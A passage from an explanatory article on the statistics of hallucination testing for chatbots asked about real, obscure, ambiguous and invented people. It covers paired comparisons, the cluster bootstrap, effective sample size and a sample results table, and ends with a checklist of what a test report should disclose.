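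When two chatbots are asked about the same names, comparing their answers name by name gives a more precise result than treating them as separate samples. Suppose the first calls 12 of the 200 people fictional and the second calls 22, with eight people on both lists. If the answers are treated as separate samples, the difference of five percentage points has an interval from about −0.4 to 10.4, so it could be due to chance. But only four people were called fictional by the first chatbot alone, and 14 by the second alone. Taking the overlap into account narrows the interval to about 0.9 to 9.1 points, which is reasonable evidence that the second chatbot makes this error more often.

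Repeated replies about the same person need more care. With five replies for each of 200 names, 60 fiction claims among 1,000 replies is again 6%. If the replies were independent, the interval would be about 4.7% to 7.7%. But suppose eight people are called fictional in all five replies, five people in two replies and ten people in one. Two-thirds of the claims come from those eight people, and a different sample of names could easily have included four or twelve such people.

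The remedy is to resample by name, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 names at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats, and keep all five replies for each name together.
2. Calculate the rate in this new set.
3. Do this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

In this example the range is roughly 3% to 9%, about twice as wide as the interval that assumed independence. Kashif and colleagues used the same method, resampling their prompts and keeping all the replies to each prompt together. If every obscure name has an invented partner, the tester should resample the pairs when comparing the two groups. The method fails when there are no cases, because every resampled set will also have none, but the limit of three divided by the number of names still applies.

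The loss of precision follows a simple formula. If each name has m replies and the correlation between replies about the same name is ρ, then

equivalent number of independent replies = total replies / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the example, ρ is about 0.69, so the 1,000 replies are worth about 266 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of replies about these 200 names would be worth only about 290 independent ones. Adding names would therefore improve the estimate much more than collecting more replies about the same names.

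Repeating a whole test has the same limitation, because it can show that the replies are stable but not how much the score depends on which questions are in the test. Itai and colleagues ran each question three times and reported how much the rates varied between runs. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on some models and found almost no variation, so they publish single runs. If we treat the 3,000 questions in version 1.1 as a random sample of similar ones, Fable 5.1's net score of 46 has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the two-point gap between it and Opus 5.5 is weak evidence of a difference.

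All these intervals are calculated as if the labels were right. If a judge model assigned the labels, correcting for its errors, as described in the previous section, will widen the intervals.

### A model report

The table below shows results for an imaginary chatbot, with 200 names in each group and five replies to the neutral question for each name. Every column adds up to 100%. A dash means the reply type can't apply to that group. For ambiguous names, a reply that correctly describes one bearer counts as a correct fact, and one that merges two bearers counts as a wrong-entity answer.

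| Response type | Well-known real | Obscure real | Ambiguous | Established fictional | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fact | 93% | 9% | 41% | 95% | – |
| Hedged answer, right | 2% | 4% | 6% | 1% | – |
| Hedged answer, wrong | 0% | 11% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Name-based guess | 0% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Fabrication | 1% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 16% |
| Wrong-entity answer | 0% | 6% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
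| False fiction claim | 0% | 6% | 1% | – | – |
| Correct denial | – | – | – | – | 9% |
| Refusal | 3% | 36% | 14% | 2% | 50% |
| Clarifying question | 1% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| Other non-answer | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 2% |

The chatbot's over-abstention rate is 4% for well-known names, and it gives non-answers about 42% of obscure ones. Its abstention rate on invented names is 57%, or 66% if correct denials count as abstentions. It denies the existence of 6% of obscure real people and 9% of invented ones, so its denials are poor evidence that a person is invented. It asks for clarification most often about ambiguous names, which suggests that these requests are not just routine.

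A single score for the obscure column would depend heavily on choices that readers can't see. The AA-Omniscience index is −32 if name-based guesses and false fiction claims both count as wrong, but −16 if the guesses count as right and the fiction claims as non-answers. Publishing the whole column lets readers make those choices themselves.

They also need to know how the tester produced it. OpenAI's 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra fell to 2% when the company republished its launch post on September 3, and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. Two researchers at Stanford told Forlini that the model's system card, the document that should explain such tests, omitted even the number of test items. With 500 items, the intervals around 2% and 4.2% would overlap, but with 10,000 they would be far apart. A usable report states at least the following:

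- The exact model version and reasoning setting, and whether another model could answer in its place. OpenAI published one score for GPT-5.6 Sol that, it later said, came from a reasoning level customers can't buy.
- The dates of the test, and the date and source of any result taken from elsewhere.
- Whether web search was on. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified.
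- The full wording of the question and system prompt, and whether the test used the API or the consumer app.
- The number of names in each group and how the tester chose and checked them.
- The number of replies per name, the randomness setting, and whether the intervals come from resampling by name.
- The label rules, including which label takes priority when several apply.
- Who or what assigned the labels, with the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each label and each chatbot.
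- Every name or reply left out, with counts by group and reason, including errors, filter blocks and retries.
- Any change to a published figure, with the old figure and the reason for the change.
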